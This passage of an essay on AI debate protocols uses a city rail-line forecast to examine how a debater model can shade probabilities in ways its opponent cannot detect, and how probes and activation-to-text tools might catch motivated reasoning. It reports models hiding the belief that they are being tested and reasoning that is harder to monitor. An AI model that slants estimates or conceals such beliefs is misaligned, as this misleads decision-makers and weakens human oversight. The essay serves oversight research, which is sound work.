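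In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator only assigns a probability to each. The prover then chooses a probability to challenge and must say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

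This gives the estimator a reason to avoid badly slanted numbers, because the prover can challenge them. But the estimator is still trying to win, and it only needs numbers that the prover can't tell from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it can always find such numbers with not much more computation than the prover uses. So a mistake that neither model can detect could survive.

The estimator can also defeat a sound argument by slightly lowering the probabilities of many of its parts. Suppose high ridership depends on ten independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.95, for a combined probability of 0.60. If the estimator lowers each number to 0.89, the combined probability falls to 0.31, and the city doesn't build. So the protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if the prover has an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in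 these probabilities. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even without that condition.

The proofs also assume that the debate can end with a question a person can judge. In a debate about computer code, that question might be which version of a program the company uses. Some questions in the rail debate are similar, such as whether a table of past ridership is accurate, but nobody can look up whether commuters will still work from home in ten years.

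In an older protocol, restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), one debater states a probability for each uncertain step. If the other debater objects, the judge samples that step many times and compares the result with the stated probability. If an error in these probabilities can change the chance of a final "yes" by no more than the error itself, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million samples. That might be feasible for a calculation a computer can repeat, but not for the opening of the city's rail line, which can happen only once.

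These protocols are still theoretical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops the prover-estimator idea further. It lists three experiments with real models in setups inspired by debate theory, but they date from 2023 and 2024, before the prover-estimator protocol existed.

### Running the same model on both sides

Unlike a consultant, a model that has prepared the case for a rail line can start fresh on the case against it, because each new conversation can begin without any record of the last.

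Researchers already swap sides to compare how persuasive models are. Carro and colleagues used two debate formats. In one, both models argued each position, and the judge saw their arguments in both orders. In the other, the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying, and the judge favoured whoever went second. A city that wanted to measure the gap between two sides' probabilities should therefore have each side go first in one run and second in another.

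Comparing the two debaters' numbers can show whether their slant matters to the decision. In the earlier example, the supporter gave 0.42 and the opponent 0.24, on opposite sides of the 1/3 threshold, so the recommendation depends on which debater the city believes. If they had given 0.20 and 0.12, both below the threshold, the city could ignore the slant, although both numbers might still be wrong.

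The number of runs the city needs depends on how much the model's answers vary. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 0.06, too large to detect a gap of 0.05 reliably. With 50 runs on each side, the standard error falls to 0.02. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, those 100 runs would cost $168, trivial next to the cost of a railway.

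Starting a new conversation also prevents a debate from affecting the model's next forecast, in the way that debating affected human debaters' forecasts. It doesn't undo habits that the model learned in training, such as the nitpicking of Kenton and colleagues' critic. To avoid those habits, the developer could save a copy of the model before debate training and take the probabilities from that copy. But the older copy would also lack any useful skills that the training added, such as spotting errors in an opponent's figures.

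Swapping sides and starting new conversations are both established in debate experiments, so the missing test of factual probabilities would need little new engineering.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it answers. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one answer, such as an expert's recommendation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they classed its reasoning as motivated. They then trained probes, which are simple predictors that take the internal activity as input, to recognise these cases. They left out any case in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

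Even before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated cases from the rest with an AUC of 65 to 82 per cent. This is the chance that a probe scores a random motivated case higher than a random other case, so guessing would get 50 per cent. Mirtaheri and Belkin also set the narrower task of telling whether a model that chose the hinted answer would have chosen it without the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it, and probes applied afterwards did better.

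The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, which fits the prediction that slant is greater where the evidence is ambiguous. For the most effective hint, the researchers inserted a fake earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already given the answer, then asked it to explain its reasoning. A debater that has argued for the rail line for three rounds is in a similar position, which is another reason to ask a fresh copy for the probability.

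A probe for debaters would have to detect more than which side a model is on. In two of the three models, probes could identify the hinted answer more than 86 per cent of the time, even when the model had resisted the hint. Similarly, finding "supporter" in a debater's internal activity would show only that the model had taken in its instructions, but the city needs to know whether the model would have given a different probability without them.

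Mirtaheri and Belkin answered the equivalent question by running the model without the hint, and used the results to train the probes. A city can do the same by running the debater without assigning it a side, which also shows how far having a side moved the probability. A probe would be most useful during a live debate or when there are too many forecasts to rerun. But it might fail on debates, since the experiment covered only multiple-choice questions with added hints.

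Other probes produce a probability directly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on statements with known labels, calibrates them on further statements, and uses a logarithmic scoring rule to choose which layer of the model to read. This could give the city a number that the debater never chose to state. But it isn't clear that the number would be the model's credence. The calibration depends on known labels, and there are none for the future ridership of a line that doesn't exist.

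*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool developed at Anthropic that puts a language model's internal activity into words. The researchers trained one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They might also reveal that a debater was inflating its estimate on purpose. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

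Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nobody appears to have tried them on a debater's probabilities. Until someone does, a suspicious reading would justify asking the question again without assigning the model a side, but it wouldn't justify correcting the debater's number.
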